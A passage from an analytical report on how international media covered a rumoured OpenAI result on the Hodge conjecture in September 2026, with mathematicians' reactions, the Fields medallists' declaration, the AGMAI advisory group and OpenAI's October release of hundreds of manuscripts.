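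The article also misstates the conjecture. It says that, on the relevant spaces, every topological hole has a skeleton made of algebraic equations, but the Hodge conjecture is only about Hodge classes. The article's version is false even for the product E×E of an elliptic curve with itself, where curves account for only some of the classes in H².

The morning article describes the mathematics better than the overnight version but reports the news less accurately. Its headline translates as "Breaking! OpenAI has taken another Millennium problem". 凤凰网 then told readers that OpenAI's team had made its progress over the past five years, probably a one-character slip of 年 (year) for 天 (day). Five years would suggest a long research programme, perhaps one with human mathematicians at its centre. It also contradicts OpenAI's account that it launched its effort on the Millennium problems on 1 September.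 The morning article also says OpenAI is preparing to publish, whereas the overnight version says it is still considering how, and this change looks less like a slip.

The overnight article starts from OpenAI's statement and adds the rumour that the problem is the Hodge conjecture. The morning article starts from the post about the Hodge conjecture, insists that it is not baseless, and presents the New York Times feature as official confirmation. This is more misleading, because OpenAI had confirmed only that there was a second problem.

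The morning article ends with a more careful list, which does not support the headline. It places Navier–Stokes under "claimed solved", pending the Clay Institute's judgement, and Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer under "rumoured to be close". The list was not a good forecast either, since it put the Riemann hypothesis among the problems with no sign of a breakthrough, and by 4 December the Clay Institute was responding to a formally verified proof of it.

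### What a careful reader could have known on 16 September

Palazzolo's report in The Information, with its single source, came out the next day. Until then, the public evidence supported only this much:

- OpenAI had told the New York Times that it had made substantial progress on a second Millennium Prize Problem in about five days, and that it had not decided how to publish.
- The problem could be any of five. The Hodge conjecture was the most popular guess, but it rested on hearsay from X that OpenAI had not confirmed.
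- The progress could be a proof, a refutation or a partial result, and there was no manuscript or Lean file from which to tell.
- Anthropic had a record-breaking elliptic curve, but neither company had announced a proof of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

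## Press coverage from 17 to 22 September

The rumour about the Hodge conjecture became a news story on 17 September, when a reporter first cited a source who knew about OpenAI's work and named the conjecture. By 22 September, outlets in the United States, China and Russia had repeated the story. Nearly all of their articles rely on that one source for the name, so they add little support to one another.

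### The Information and Decrypt

Palazzolo opened the newsletter by recalling that mathematicians had accused OpenAI earlier that month of trying to "steal their thunder". The headline described the company as close to solving another Millennium problem.

*Учёные тратили на это всю жизнь, а ИИ-модель справилась за смену* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian cybersecurity site SecurityLab, describes Palazzolo's report in detail. Palazzolo's source, a person familiar with OpenAI's work, said employees expected a solution to the Hodge conjecture relatively soon. The company was discussing how to involve the mathematical community in a possible announcement, to avoid another conflict like the one over Navier–Stokes. People at OpenAI also linked its success in mathematics to the development of systems that can increasingly improve their own methods of solving hard problems. That would explain why a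 company with no obvious commercial use for the Hodge conjecture would devote computing power to it.

"Close to solving" is a stronger claim than "employees expect a solution" because it describes the state of an argument, not just how confident some people are about it. In mathematics, people can be confident in an argument that is still far from a proof, since the last missing step may be as hard as the original problem. An example from work on the Hodge conjecture is the simple strategy of Mumford and Tate, which Mumford's fourfold ruled out.

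OpenAI's employees had grounds for optimism about the Hodge conjecture. Their agents had needed only 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI reported in a 21 September post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems. But the source was still describing a forecast, made by employees about their own company's model.

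On 10 September OpenAI spoke of progress it had already made. A week later, the source spoke of a solution that was still to come. If both were talking about the Hodge conjecture, then as far as the source knew, OpenAI had neither a complete proof nor a counterexample by 17 September. Most of the later coverage left this out, although it is at least as informative as the name of the problem.

Palazzolo's report is better evidence for the name than the post on X that had circulated a week earlier. A reporter knows who the source is and can judge whether that person is in a position to know, while nobody knew where the poster had heard the claim. But the rumour had been public for a week, so even a source at OpenAI, or a friend of someone there, could have picked it up from X. The report counts as independent confirmation only if the source knew about the work directly, and there was no second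 source to help establish that.

On the same day, Decrypt, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, reported OpenAI's own statement about a second problem and stressed that the company would not say which problem it meant. The two reports are compatible, since OpenAI could have been working on the Hodge conjecture and declined to say so. Decrypt's report indicates that OpenAI claimed progress on some Millennium problem, and Palazzolo's indicates that one person believed the problem was the Hodge conjecture. Even together, they do not show that OpenAI claimed progress on the Hodge conjecture.

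### The Chinese notices

Chinese outlets picked up the story within hours. TMTPost, a Chinese technology and business site, published the notice *OpenAI据报接近解决又一“千禧年大奖难题”* (2026) at 10:17 p.m. Beijing time on 17 September (10:17 a.m. in New York). Six minutes later the portal Sina carried a notice from the news outlet Jiemian with the same headline and almost the same wording. The headline translates as "OpenAI reportedly close to solving another 'Millennium Prize Problem', may conquer the Hodge conjecture".

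Each notice reports in three sentences that OpenAI is close to solving the Hodge conjecture, that its employees expect this may happen before long, and that the problem is one of seven that carry a $1 million prize. The wording is careful in places, with "reportedly" in the headline and "may" in the employees' forecast. The sourcing is much weaker than in the original, however. The notices cite only "reports", so a reader could not trace the story to The Information or learn that it depended on one person.

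This omission also changes who seems to be speaking. Palazzolo had one source, who described what employees expected. TMTPost wrote "OpenAI employees expect" without attribution, as if several employees had told a reporter so. Jiemian's notice is nearly identical, so someone who saw both might mistake them for two independent reports that agreed.

Neither notice mentions the dispute over Navier–Stokes or the discussions about how to publish. The only other warning in TMTPost's notice is the site's standard line that its content is for reference and not investment advice.

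### SecurityLab's headline and text

Antipov's article of 20 September is the most careful of the retellings, but its headline is the least accurate. The headline translates as "Scientists spent their whole lives on this, and an AI model managed it in one shift", followed by "OpenAI is taking the Hodge conjecture by storm". A reader would conclude that a model had solved the problem in about eight hours.

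Antipov contradicts this in the article's second paragraph, where he writes that no proof is public and that OpenAI has not confirmed it was working on the Hodge conjecture. He correctly notes that OpenAI had announced substantial progress on a second Millennium problem without naming it or giving a date, and that the name came from a single source. He adds that even a convincing proof would have to meet the Clay Institute's conditions.

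The article contains no figure for how long OpenAI spent on the Hodge conjecture. The only duration in it is 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, so the headline writer probably applied that figure to the wrong problem. The headline would be wrong even for Navier–Stokes, since 88 hours is eleven eight-hour shifts.

According to the line under the headline, the main question is no longer the speed of computation but whether the mathematical community will recognise the result. This is a subtler mistake, because it presupposes a result, and on 20 September mathematicians had none they could recognise or reject.

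### Gizmodo and iXBT

iXBT's *OpenAI близка к решению ещё одной задачи тысячелетия — гипотезы Ходжа* (2026), an article on a Russian consumer technology site, came out late on 22 September. In the text, iXBT attributes the news to The Information, but the only source it links at the end is the American technology site Gizmodo. The report had therefore probably passed through one more newsroom before it reached iXBT's readers.

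Gizmodo was already covering OpenAI's quarrel with mathematicians before the Hodge report. McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'*, reported that the company had withdrawn its sponsorship of a competition at the California Institute of Technology after mathematicians there criticised it in an open letter. One hundred teams were to compete for the best answer to the question of how to use AI responsibly to augment human understanding of mathematics. Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, announced the withdrawal on X on 10 September, the same day that the company's statement about a second problem appeared in the New York Times. iXBT mentions the withdrawal and the open letters as background to the Hodge story.

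iXBT's most consequential change was to place the source "inside the company". A person familiar with OpenAI's work might be an employee, but might equally be an outside mathematician whom the company had consulted, an investor, or a former colleague of someone on the team. An employee could have read the argument itself, while an outsider might know only that the staff were optimistic. iXBT's wording therefore made the report seem to come from someone closer to the mathematics than Antipov's fuller account justifies.

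iXBT also left out OpenAI's own statement about a second problem. This omission makes the case look weaker than it was, because readers learned about the anonymous source but not that the company had publicly claimed substantial progress on something. The article does end with a clear warning that nobody had published or independently checked a proof, and that the story concerned a possible result.

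### What changed in the retelling

The following table compares the reports. It excludes the Gizmodo article on the sponsorship because that article predates the news about the Hodge conjecture.

| Report | Main claim | Source cited | Does it say OpenAI named the problem? | How Navier–Stokes comes in | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palazzolo, 17 September | OpenAI is close to solving another Millennium problem | One person with knowledge of the work | No, the name comes from the source | Opens with the accusations against OpenAI | Employees expect a solution but do not yet have one |
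| Decrypt, 17 September | OpenAI reports progress on a second problem | OpenAI's statement | No, it stresses that OpenAI would not say | As the first of the two problems | The problem has no name |
| TMTPost, 17 September | OpenAI is reportedly close and may conquer the Hodge conjecture | Unspecified reports | Does not address this | Only through the word "another" | "Reportedly"; standard disclaimer |
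| Jiemian, 17 September | Same headline as TMTPost | Unspecified reports | Does not address this | Only through the word "another" | "Reportedly" |
| Antipov, 20 September | A model did in one shift what took scientists a lifetime | The Information's source, "familiar with" OpenAI's work | No, it says OpenAI has not confirmed the name | As the reason for OpenAI to publish more carefully | One source and no public proof |
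| iXBT, 22 September | OpenAI is close to solving the Hodge conjecture | The Information's source, "inside the company" | Does not address this | As a result that angered mathematicians | No published or independently checked proof |

Antipov's text, published three days after the original, is more explicit about the limits of the evidence than the notices that appeared within hours, so the coverage did not become more exaggerated with each retelling. The worst errors are in the parts that people see first, such as headlines and summaries, and the corrections tend to come further down. Chinese coverage on 11 September had followed the same pattern.

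Palazzolo's headline refers to "solving" the problem, which could mean either proving or refuting the conjecture. Antipov and iXBT narrow this to a "proof of the Hodge conjecture" that OpenAI might publish. According to the rumour that prompted Cao's essay, however, OpenAI had found a counterexample, in which case there would be no such proof. The Chinese notices keep the ambiguity, since their verbs for solving and conquering a problem work for either outcome.

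The descriptions of the mathematics also vary. Antipov describes the conjecture as the question of whether certain topological properties of shapes defined by algebraic equations can always be described through simpler algebraic parts. That is roughly right, since the word "certain" restricts the claim to Hodge classes. iXBT describes a link between complicated spaces and simpler geometric objects from which one could build them. But the conjecture is about Hodge classes on a variety, and doesn't claim that one can build the variety itself from simpler pieces.

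### Navier–Stokes and Hodge as one story

Except for the two short notices, every report that named the Hodge conjecture also told readers about Navier–Stokes, but for different purposes.

Some coverage presented Navier–Stokes and Hodge as a run of conquests, beginning on 11 September, when 凤凰网 imagined AI knocking three Millennium problems off their horses in a month and declared that the singularity had arrived. Later reports used milder but still military language, such as "conquer" in TMTPost and storming in SecurityLab's headline. On this view, the success with Navier–Stokes is the main reason to believe the report about Hodge.

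It is a reason, though not a very strong one. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents had to construct one breakdown in each of two settings, whereas no single construction can prove the Hodge conjecture. Finding a counterexample would be closer to what they had done, but they would also have to rule out every combination of subvarieties. The more than 100 other problems in OpenAI's post of 21 September are better evidence of general ability, because they come from most areas of mathematics.

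Palazzolo's opening can also be read as suggesting that OpenAI had got into trouble over one famous problem and was about to do so again. iXBT goes further, spending a paragraph on criticism of the company before returning to the Hodge conjecture. The history is relevant because a company that left key predecessors out of its first paper might do the same in its second. But none of the reports identified anyone working on the Hodge conjecture who was in the position of Buckmaster and Alpöge. The obvious risk there was more ordinary: OpenAI might build on the work of people such as Markman without giving them enough credit.

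Antipov had a better reason for pairing the two announcements. In his account, the conflict over Navier–Stokes had made deciding how to publish a separate task for OpenAI, and the next result would show how the company handled it. This follows directly from what the source said about avoiding a repeat of that conflict. It also holds whether or not the Hodge conjecture was nearly solved, since OpenAI would have to decide how to publish any major result.

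All three readings hide a difference between the claims. OpenAI had published a paper and Lean files for Navier–Stokes on the day of the announcement, but only one phrase about the second problem, and it was someone else who named that problem as the Hodge conjecture. An article that presents both as things OpenAI says it has done or is about to do makes a theorem that anyone could check look as uncertain as a rumour, or makes the rumour look as credible as the theorem. Both happened in this coverage. SecurityLab's headline attributed the working time for Navier–Stokes to the Hodge conjecture, and iXBT's article made the Navier–Stokes proof look harder to check than it was.

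### Whether the Navier–Stokes proof lacked a transparent check

iXBT told its readers that scientists had questioned the origin of the Navier–Stokes result and pointed to the lack of a transparent procedure for checking it. It did not name the scientists. The point about origin is fair, because Buckmaster had publicly asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from his and Alpöge's drafts. The point about checking was wrong by the time iXBT made it, at least for the mathematics.

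In its coverage of the announcement, The Rundown AI, an AI industry newsletter, had pointed out that the public Lean files allowed reproducible checks, though specialists still had to compare the theorem with the official problem. Outsiders could run the checks and make the comparison without OpenAI's permission. This is in some ways more open than ordinary peer review, in which anonymous referees read a paper in private and usually don't publish what they checked.

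TVP World, an English-language Polish broadcaster, had accurately reported both that there was a Lean version and that mathematicians had not yet independently accepted the result. InternetUA's *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (2026), a Ukrainian report of 14 September on OpenAI's feud with mathematicians, said more bluntly that OpenAI's proofs remained unverified. That is defensible if "verified" means that experts have read and accepted the argument, but misleading for a proof that had already passed a computer check. iXBT may have started from reports like these and concluded from the lack of a verdict that there was no procedure for reaching one.

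OpenAI was not transparent about how it had found the proof. 华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助* reported that the science journalist Kenneth Chang had asked whether anyone at OpenAI could convincingly explain how its agents had constructed the proof. The model was not public, so nobody outside the company could repeat the run. The Rundown AI also noted that OpenAI's description of the model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra was the company's own assessment and was not based on a controlled comparison. Lean cannot resolve these questions, because it has no access to the prompts, the training data or the false starts.

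The mathematicians' published complaints were rather different from iXBT's summary. 华尔街见闻 reported that mathematicians objected in the Caltech letter to having to verify, correct and sometimes refute AI companies' results without pay or credit. They assumed that the results could be checked, and their complaint was about who had to do the checking and how much of it there was.

iXBT's own arithmetic is also hard to reconcile with its remark. It reported that two of the seven Millennium problems had been solved, which must mean the Poincaré conjecture and Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine had likewise treated Navier–Stokes as resolved on the day of the announcement, although the Clay Institute had given no verdict. If there had been no transparent way to check the proof, iXBT would have had little reason to add it to the count. The remark would have suited the Hodge conjecture much better, since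 there outsiders really did have no paper to read and no file to run.

### The reported delay

According to Antipov, Palazzolo reported that OpenAI was discussing how to work with mathematicians on a possible announcement. Antipov concluded that even if OpenAI finished a proof, it might not present it immediately. iXBT wrote that the company might postpone the announcement while it tried to build a relationship with mathematicians, but its subheading referred to a possible delay in "publication of the proof". Neither article reported that OpenAI had decided on a delay or gave a length for one.

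There is much better evidence that OpenAI held these discussions than that they concerned the Hodge conjecture. On 10 September OpenAI had told the New York Times that it was considering how to publish its progress prudently. 华尔街见闻 reported that when the company withdrew from the Caltech event, Roberts acknowledged that rapid progress in AI would disrupt mathematics and said OpenAI wanted more exchange with mathematicians. In its post of 21 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding "internal discussions on the best way to inform the community". This suggests that Palazzolo's source had some knowledge of OpenAI, but it doesn't confirm what the source said about the Hodge conjecture, because the discussions could have concerned any of the company's new results.

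The same post introduced OpenAI's cooperation with an independent group of mathematicians. Darth Sahara (2026), writing under a pseudonym on iXBT, reported in *Ведущие математики создали независимую группу для работы с ИИ-компаниями* that OpenAI had first invited several mathematicians to join an external advisory board. They instead set up their own unpaid group, with a website hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on coordinating the publication of the many results the company attributed to its internal model. The group said it was not vouching for the number, content, correctness or origin of those results.

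iXBT published this article nine minutes before the one on the Hodge conjecture, and Darth Sahara wrote both. The Hodge article mentions OpenAI's attempt to improve relations with mathematicians, but refers to the group only through a link at the end. Readers who followed the link would have found the most concrete evidence for the more cautious approach that The Information had described. In a follow-up on 23 September, iXBT explained that OpenAI intended to consult the group's members about the importance of new results, their preparation for publication and their presentation to other scientists. Its summary of OpenAI's post includes Navier–Stokes and the more than 100 other problems, but no result on the Hodge conjecture.

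Waiting could have dealt with some of the objections to the first announcement. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, which left little time to trace earlier work or explain the ideas. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, the mathematician Martin Hairer, a member of the new group, complained about recent results that companies had released on their own websites with "abject levels of scholarship and only minimal presentation effort" (Hairer, 2026). He was writing about the releases in general. A few more weeks of work on citations and exposition would answer his complaint, but would not show what data OpenAI had used to train its model.

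The leak also undid part of the benefit of the delay. A delay protects other mathematicians best if they either know nothing about the result or can read it. After 17 September, specialists in Hodge theory had heard that OpenAI might soon solve their central problem, but they could not tell whether it was about to prove the conjecture or refute it, or which of their own projects would still be worth finishing. The rumour could discourage them. Tao had warned of a different risk, that rumours about what mathematicians were working on could set off an AI company's agents.

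The possible delay also made the report very hard to test, because OpenAI would publish nothing for a while whether it was being careful with a proof or had only a promising approach that later failed. Before the report, each week of silence after the statement of 10 September would have been slight evidence against a finished result. Once readers had heard that the company might hold back on purpose, they could infer very little from its silence.

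## Mathematicians' responses in September

Many mathematicians spoke publicly about OpenAI in September, but very few were responding to the report about the Hodge conjecture. Most either objected to the company's conduct over Navier–Stokes or worried about what AI companies in general were doing to mathematics. The best-known letters could not have been replies to the report, which appeared in Palazzolo's newsletter on 17 September. Mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had published their letter by 10 September, and 25 Fields Medal winners published theirs on 11 September.

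The lack of comment afterwards is easy to understand, since outsiders did not know whether OpenAI was trying to prove the conjecture or refute it, and they had plenty of published work to discuss instead. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) complained on 10 September that whenever he was ready to post on the subject, something massive happened. The week before, it was the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and then it was Navier–Stokes.

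### The rumour of a counterexample

Claire Voisin, Burt Totaro, Eyal Markman and Daniel Litt, who all work on Hodge theory or algebraic cycles, were among the people best placed to judge the report, but none of them appears to have commented on it publicly in September. Litt published a blog post about mathematics and AI on 13 September, four days before the report, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, recommended the post in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026).

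The only known response by a named author is Cao's essay, which was online by 17 September. It opens with the rumour that OpenAI "may very possibly have constructed a counterexample". Cao gives no source and does not describe the counterexample, so the essay is evidence only that the rumour was circulating.

The rumour is also hard to reconcile with what Palazzolo's source said. If OpenAI had already constructed a counterexample, its employees would not still have been expecting a solution. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI had a candidate, a particular Hodge class on a particular variety, but had not yet proved that the class was not algebraic. Candidates are easy to find, since Weil's construction still supplies them in dimensions six and above. Proving that one is not algebraic is hard, and Weil never managed to do it.

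Cao's essay explains why a counterexample seemed believable. At first the conjecture looked like a natural extension of Lefschetz's theorem, and there was little reason to doubt it. Weil, who knew the subject well and wrote the book that largely fixed the notation mathematicians use today, came to doubt it in 1965. Cao thinks Weil may have got as close as anyone to a counterexample.

This history makes a counterexample imaginable but gives little indication of how likely one was in 2026. Cao describes fifty years in which nobody could prove that Weil classes are algebraic, but does not mention that Markman proved this for abelian fourfolds in 2025. After Markman's theorem, any counterexample among Weil classes would need an abelian variety of dimension six or more.

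There is no good evidence of which outcome specialists expected. 凤凰网 reported that some scholars firmly believed the conjecture and others were inclined to look for counterexamples, but it named none of them. Specialists also did not say publicly what would convince them. The part to examine would be the obstruction in a counterexample, or the step from a Hodge class to subvarieties in a proof, since earlier attempts at a proof failed at that step.

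### Objections to OpenAI's conduct

The Caltech letter contained the most practical complaint, about unpaid and uncredited checking. On 10 September, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of the Mathathon, the Caltech competition. The withdrawal did not address that complaint, and it took money away from an event about human understanding of mathematics, which OpenAI's critics wanted to protect.

Other critics focused on how OpenAI had come to work on Navier–Stokes. On 19 September, two days after the Hodge report, theHigherGeometer (2026) was still writing about this on Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians. The user wrote that an AI company had acted against a pair of mathematicians "on the smell of a rumour", and that "(most of?)" the mathematical community had rightly scorned it. Nobody had measured how many mathematicians felt this way.

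Some of the official reaction was warmer. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (10 September 2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and stressed that OpenAI's paper was the output of mathematicians and AI models working together. It also raised questions about authorship, credit and open access to research tools. Access matters for any later result because the model that solved Navier–Stokes was available only inside OpenAI.

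### The Fields medallists' declaration

The most prominent response was a declaration about mathematics as a whole, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Terence Tao posted on his blog on 11 September (Tao, 2026). The first 25 signatories had all won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. One of them, Pierre Deligne, wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the Hodge conjecture. The declaration mentions neither the conjecture nor OpenAI, although the company had announced its progress on a second Millennium problem the day before Tao's post.

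The signatories had been discussing the text for about a week. Tao regretted that they had no time to consult as widely as the organisers of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) had done. The International Mathematical Union endorsed that declaration, a community initiative dated 2 June. The medallists invited others to sign their own text, and by 16 September more than 7,200 people had done so.

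AI researchers use "misalignment" to mean that a system pursues something other than what its makers intended. The medallists apply the term to the companies. They argue that famous problems are landmarks because solving one used to be a reliable sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. In the medallists' view, an AI company that treats the problems as benchmarks can get the solution without the understanding, so a solution no longer shows that anyone has understood something new. They fear that the mass production of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground".

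The medallists add that supervisors give students problems mainly to develop their skills, so a problem can be useful long before anyone solves it. They also say that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work, which raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

The history of the Hodge conjecture supports the claim that unsolved problems lead to new mathematics. Gross's result and Deligne's theorem both grew out of Weil's ideas about the conjecture, although neither man settled it. If a machine had settled it in 1970, Gross and Deligne might never have found these results. In a related point, Cao suggests that the age of AI may most need mathematicians like Weil, who often saw which conjectures mattered without solving them himself.

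But the same history also suggests that a "true/false" answer to the Hodge conjecture could be very valuable, at least if the answer were "false". Weil wrote that a counterexample would be a service to geometers. He wanted one even if no deep theory came with it, because it would save people from trying to prove something false. A proof that nobody understood would be less welcome, since mathematicians hope that a proof would explain where the subvarieties come from.

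In the declaration, the medallists write that mathematicians, AI companies and society must address the issues urgently, but they make no specific demands and do not ask any company to stop, delay or disclose anything. They also say AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study. Antipov fairly summarised the criticism for Russian readers as concerning the speed of publication, independent checking, authorship and understanding, not the use of AI itself.

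Tao's signature attracted attention because he had been optimistic about AI for years. Howlett noted in the Scientific American article *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. On 9 September Tao looked back on "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings and wrote that the situation had become much worse, as companies raced to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. In the passage that Willison quoted, Tao compared good open problems to a resource that people were now mining in a non-renewable way.

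That same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics. They had been planning it since before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and the anger over that announcement strengthened their movement. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an early signatory of the declaration, told Howlett that many in the field had come to see the current relationship between mathematics and AI companies as harmful and short-sighted.

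### Mathematicians who disagreed

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration, including that mathematics faced a crisis, but he did not sign it. The medallists describe solving problems as a tool for reaching the real goal, conceptual understanding. Gowers thinks some mathematicians work this way while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he places himself nearer the second group. He did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong.

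He illustrated the value of unsolved problems with a story from his childhood. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but discovered a rule about repeated differences that helped him when he later met the topic in class. Although he refused to sign, he agrees with the medallists that people learn from working on problems. He disagrees that there is one correct reason for doing so.

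Gowers also disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free access to others, but had never paid him. He runs a group in Cambridge that tries to make computers prove theorems by first understanding how people do it. The success of language models had removed one of the group's main motivations. He considered this more a reason to be against AI than for it.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published on the website Proofs and Prompts, contains two sharper criticisms. One is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. He predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well". He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that no single person can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands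 of pages. In his view, building on a formally verified machine proof would extend that practice. He added that if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines, that would itself be a discovery.

Nguyen's argument works well for a theorem that people want to use, but less well for one they want explained. Many results in algebraic geometry assume the Hodge conjecture, and a verified proof would make them unconditional even if nobody understood the proof. He compares the change to satellite navigation, which made the old skill of finding longitude unnecessary. Sailors only wanted to know where they were, but geometers also want to know why a Hodge class should come from subvarieties. He does not address the complaints about attribution and haste, which would still apply even if he were right about understanding.

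M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, also criticized the declaration. He agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but found it naïve to complain that large companies have commercial goals. He wrote that universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for doing it efficiently. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to use their standing to change how the profession rewards people. He also asked why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems and then go no further.

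Doğan's criticism is the more useful of the two for judging what happened next. A declaration without demands can attract thousands of signatures because people who want different things can all support it. But the lack of demands left OpenAI free to decide what would count as an answer.

### The advisory group and OpenAI's replies

According to Hairer, who had signed the declaration, OpenAI proposed an external advisory board in response to it. Mathematicians instead set up an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement. They introduced it on 21 September in AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog.

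AGMAI's website lists nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten are Fields medallists, but only Hairer was among the declaration's first 25 signatories, so the group was not just the people who wrote the declaration. Charles has written about absolute Hodge classes, so he was well qualified to assess a manuscript on the Hodge conjecture.

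The group offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, and promised to publish its recommendations. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) quoted Wood as saying the goal was to work for the best interests of mathematics. The group also asked other mathematicians for suggestions through an online form.

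Hairer wrote his post partly to correct what he called a torrent of misinformation, evidently including doubts about the group's independence. He said that nobody outside the nine took part in their conversations and that OpenAI had not contacted all of them at the start. The Institute for Advanced Study provided their legal, technical and communications support. The group had accepted no limits on what they could say in public or whose advice they could seek, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". Hairer admitted that they might do a terrible job of representing mathematicians.

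These arrangements counter the suspicion that OpenAI was paying for approval, but they give the group no power, since each company remains responsible for its own decisions. OpenAI could ignore the group's advice, although doing so would be embarrassing once the advice was public. Because of confidentiality, the members could not have told anyone if OpenAI had shown them a result on the Hodge conjecture, so outsiders could learn nothing from their silence.

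OpenAI published a post on the same day. The company acknowledged that the pace of the model's progress had surprised even its own mathematicians, and said it wanted to inform the community in order to "prepare and adapt the field". It justified the work partly by the wide range of applications that new mathematics might have. The post responds to the complaint about rushed announcements by discussing how to tell people about results, but it hardly addresses the medallists' main question of whether companies should pursue famous problems as benchmarks at all.

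In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) cited OpenAI's denial of the allegation about Buckmaster's data and concluded that there was no basis for saying the company had copied the private research. That fairly describes the public evidence, although the denial comes from the company itself.

### What OpenAI could have done before it had a proof

OpenAI could have met several of these demands in September, whether or not it had solved anything.

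Most simply, the company could have given notice by naming the second problem and saying whether it was looking for a proof or a counterexample. But a rival laboratory might then have put its own agents on the problem, and mathematicians might have abandoned good projects because of an approach that later failed. A confidential warning to a few specialists would have reduced both risks.

Companies also need notice from mathematicians, so that they can find out whether they are about to overtake somebody. Buckmaster's experience shows why this is difficult. He did not tell OpenAI which problem he had solved even before the dispute, and few people in his position would be more open after it. A trusted intermediary could compare the two sides' plans without revealing either. AGMAI might have been able to do this, but its announced task was to advise on results that OpenAI already had.

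Credit is harder to settle early, because nobody can say whose ideas a proof uses until it exists. A proof might extend Markman's methods, while a counterexample might rest on an obstruction that nobody had considered. A company can still adopt rules beforehand, such as searching the literature before publication and never excluding a collaborator because of their employer. It can also keep records. OpenAI's agents had access to a stored copy of the internet, according to Awan, so a log of the papers they opened would show where to begin with citations, though it would miss what the model had learned in training.

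While the work is still going on, a company can choose referees, agree to pay them and settle the terms of confidentiality. For the Hodge conjecture, it would be even more useful to ask specialists to approve a statement of the problem in Lean. This would remove much of the risk that the computer checks the wrong theorem, and the same statement would serve for either outcome, because a proof and a refutation would rely on the same definitions. But the referees can't start checking the argument until they have a manuscript.

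The medallists cared most about understanding, which has to come last. OpenAI could have allowed more time for exposition before publishing, but other mathematicians would still have had to simplify the ideas, teach them and connect them to the rest of the subject, which no company can do for them in advance. They may not want to do this work for a company they distrust.

The medallists objected to using famous problems as benchmarks, and a company can act on that objection only while a problem is still open. OpenAI set its agents to work on the Hodge conjecture on 1 September, ten days before the declaration, and afterwards gave no public sign that it would leave the problem to mathematicians.

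## The October result on abelian varieties with complex multiplication

OpenAI first published a result on the Hodge conjecture on 6 October 2026, when it put 722 manuscripts on GitHub that report solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). One manuscript proves the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties, whatever their dimension, but none solves a Millennium Prize Problem.

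### The release

Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimated very roughly in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that each result cost between $100 and $1,000, whereas OpenAI had spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes.

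By their count, OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, and 42% come with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI published its prompts for just ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October it had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research mathematics.

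Several results come close to a Millennium problem without solving it. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and one manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Another concerns the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture for elliptic curves whose Selmer corank, an upper bound for the rank, is 0 or 1.

### The theorem

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 problems, lists the Hodge result as number 032 in OpenAI's repository. The theorem is that every Hodge class on every complex abelian variety with complex multiplication is algebraic. This is the full Hodge conjecture for these varieties, in every codimension.

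According to the repository, the CM proof is one of two results that OpenAI produced outside its fixed procedure. The other is the theorem about zeros of the zeta function, since Leech and colleagues report that it was also produced outside that procedure. The three-hour average therefore doesn't indicate how much computing the CM proof took.

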